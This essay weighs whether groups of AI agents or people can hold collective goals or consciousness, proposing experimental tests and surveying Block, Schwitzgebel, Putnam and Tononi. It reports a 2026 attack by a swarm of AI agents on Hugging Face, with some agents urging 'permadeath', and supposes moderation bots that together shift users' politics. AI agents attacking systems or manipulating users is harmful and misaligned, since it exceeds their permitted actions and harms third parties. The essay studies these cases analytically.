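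A group of AI systems could gain a new capability or a new goal without gaining the other. Separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound, even if the group had no goal of doing so. As an example of an emergent goal, Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each try only to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome content, but together systematically shift users' political opinions. In 2025 they called the subject quite speculative. They cited simple robots, inspired by termites, that build large structures without central control, but knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents such as language models.

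The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the idea more popular. CBS News reports that roughly 1,200 agents divided up the work and posted more than 70,000 messages to one another, and that 700 eventually took part in the attack. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compared such swarms to bees, which he said "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Some agents urged others to accept "permadeath", even if that meant failing at their goals. A software engineer said this language was very like that of a hive mind or a cult.

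The attack is strong evidence of a collective capability but weaker evidence of a collective goal, because each agent may already have had the relevant aim from its own training and task. In that case Quinton's simple account is enough, and "the swarm wanted to get in" means that many of its agents did. The appeals to accept permadeath may show that some agents ranked the group's success above their own, but that would be a goal of those agents, not of the group. Or the appeals may show only that models trained on human writing have picked up the vocabulary of games and fiction.

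Another weakness of the comparison with bees is that natural selection has not shaped agents in a test as a group. Krueger notes that everything bees do serves the survival and reproduction of the hive, and natural selection explains why.

### How to test for a group goal

Someone who thinks that a group has a goal should name the goal before testing for it, since it is easy to find one afterwards that fits whatever the group did. One test is to replace the members. A court may keep to a line of decisions long after the judges who began it have retired, which suggests that the aim survives in its records and procedures. Copies of the same language model are poor replacements because they have the same tendencies. A better test is to bring in agents running a different model, give them no instructions about the goal, and see whether the group still pursues it. If it does, but deleting one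 note from the shared store makes it stop, the group was probably following a single member's instruction.

Another test is to push the group away from its supposed goal and see whether it recovers, as a termite colony does when it repairs a broken mound. Recovery alone doesn't show that the group has a goal, because a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and ten majority followers return to consensus when someone flips one of their choices. Recovery is more convincing if the group finds a new route when an experimenter blocks the usual one.

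Even then, the group may only have a flexible reflex, so an experimenter should also change what the group's actions achieve. Suppose the dark patch in a tank of shiners jumped to the opposite side whenever the school turned towards it. A school that had darkness as its goal, and could learn, would start to turn towards the light, while one that merely swims faster in bright water would keep turning towards the patch.

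This kind of change can also distinguish a group's goal from its members' goals. Suppose engineers remove the political slant that the moderation bots have introduced, and the bots bring it back. They may do so only because slanted posts increase engagement. To test this, the engineers could change the ranking of posts so that slant reduces engagement. If the slant disappears, the bots were pursuing engagement and the slant was a by-product. If they keep restoring it even though it reduces engagement, and replacement bots do the same, a group goal becomes the better explanation.

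### A nation organised like a brain

A group that passed all these tests might still feel nothing. Pettit says his claim about group agents is consistent with denying any kind of collective consciousness. List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, compares AI systems with corporations because both are non-human, goal-directed agents, but treats the possibility of AI systems becoming conscious as very hypothetical. To infer consciousness from agency, one needs a theory of what consciousness requires.

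Functionalism is one such theory. It identifies a mental state with its role, which is how the state responds to inputs and other mental states and what it causes. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block objected to it with a thought experiment. Every person in China does the job of one neuron, much as Dneprov's mathematicians did the jobs of a computer's parts, and signals to others by two-way radio. Satellites display the system's current state to everyone. Radio also connects the nation to an artificial body, which sends it sensory signals and carries out its commands.

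If the nation copies the organisation of a brain in pain, functionalism implies that the nation is in pain. Block found this very hard to believe. He grants that the nation computes what a brain computes and can control a body as a person does. He doubts only that this is enough for the nation to have experiences, so his example separates consciousness from both computation and agency.

Some functionalists, including Dennett, accept that the nation would have a mind. They can answer like the delegate in Dneprov's story, and add that a citizen with a radio is in no better position than a neuron to notice the mind of the whole. The argument then depends on how far we should trust our intuition about a case unlike any we have met. Even if the functionalists are right, real groups aren't wired like a brain, so we can't conclude anything from this case about a market or a swarm of agents.

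### Ants that love Shakespeare

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, uses invented aliens to make group consciousness seem more plausible. The Antareans look like woolly mammoths, but they talk, marry, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects in place of neurons. Each insect has its own nervous system, and none knows who Shakespeare was. If Antareans lived among us, we would take them to be conscious. Materialists hold that consciousness depends on how matter is organised, and Schwitzgebel thinks they would have no good reason to abandon that judgement on learning about the insects or the small gaps between them.

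Schwitzgebel also argues that if rabbits are conscious, consciousness doesn't require human intelligence, so a group need not be as clever as an Antarean to be conscious. The United States is a group of people spread over a large area, and it takes in information, responds to its surroundings, pursues goals and issues reports about its own condition. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, in addition to its individual citizens.

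He presents this as a conditional claim and admits that the argument has gaps. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good way to keep materialism but avoid the conclusion, or become more sceptical of this style of metaphysics.

The step from the Antareans to the United States is the weakest. An Antarean's speech and behavior would convince us that it is conscious, and no single insect in its head could explain them. But conscious people write the United States' reports on its own condition, and their minds are enough to explain what those reports contain. Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that rabbits write no reports, yet we believe they are conscious. But our confidence about rabbits rests partly on how similar their brains are to ours, and the United States has no such similarity.

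### Can one mind contain others?

Some theories rule out group consciousness by denying that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1965 that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each feel pain. Schwitzgebel notes that Putnam's only argument for this was that he wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single feelers of pain. Block challenged the principle by imagining that tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each took over the work of a neuron, without changing your behavior. You would then have conscious parts, so by Putnam's principle you could no longer feel pain.

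Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory restricts more systematically which systems are conscious. According to the theory, consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, so even a photodiode might have a tiny amount. But if one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. On this view, two people in conversation don't form a third mind, because each brain integrates far more information than the conversation does. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016) uses this theory to argue, tentatively, that group agents lack consciousness.

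Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could in principle integrate more information than a human brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness, perhaps because of a single postal vote, without behaving any differently.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposes a more specific restriction, which depends on how a group's members relate to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that this restriction may not exclude all existing groups of people, makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and looks ad hoc. His last objection also applies to Putnam's principle.

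These restrictions would not necessarily apply to a group of language models. Putnam's principle excludes a group only if its members can feel pain. If language models feel nothing, the principle does not rule out that a thousand of them together could feel something, but it does not support that idea either.

Measures of synergy don't settle whether a group has goals or a mind. Riedl states that the synergy he found among guessing agents should not be taken to imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness. He regards it as a property of how parts relate to a whole, and notes that similar structure arises in much simpler systems, such as models of contagion. Even someone who accepted Tononi's theory would have to show that a group integrates more information than any of its members does, which Riedl's tests did not do because they compared only the agents' guesses.
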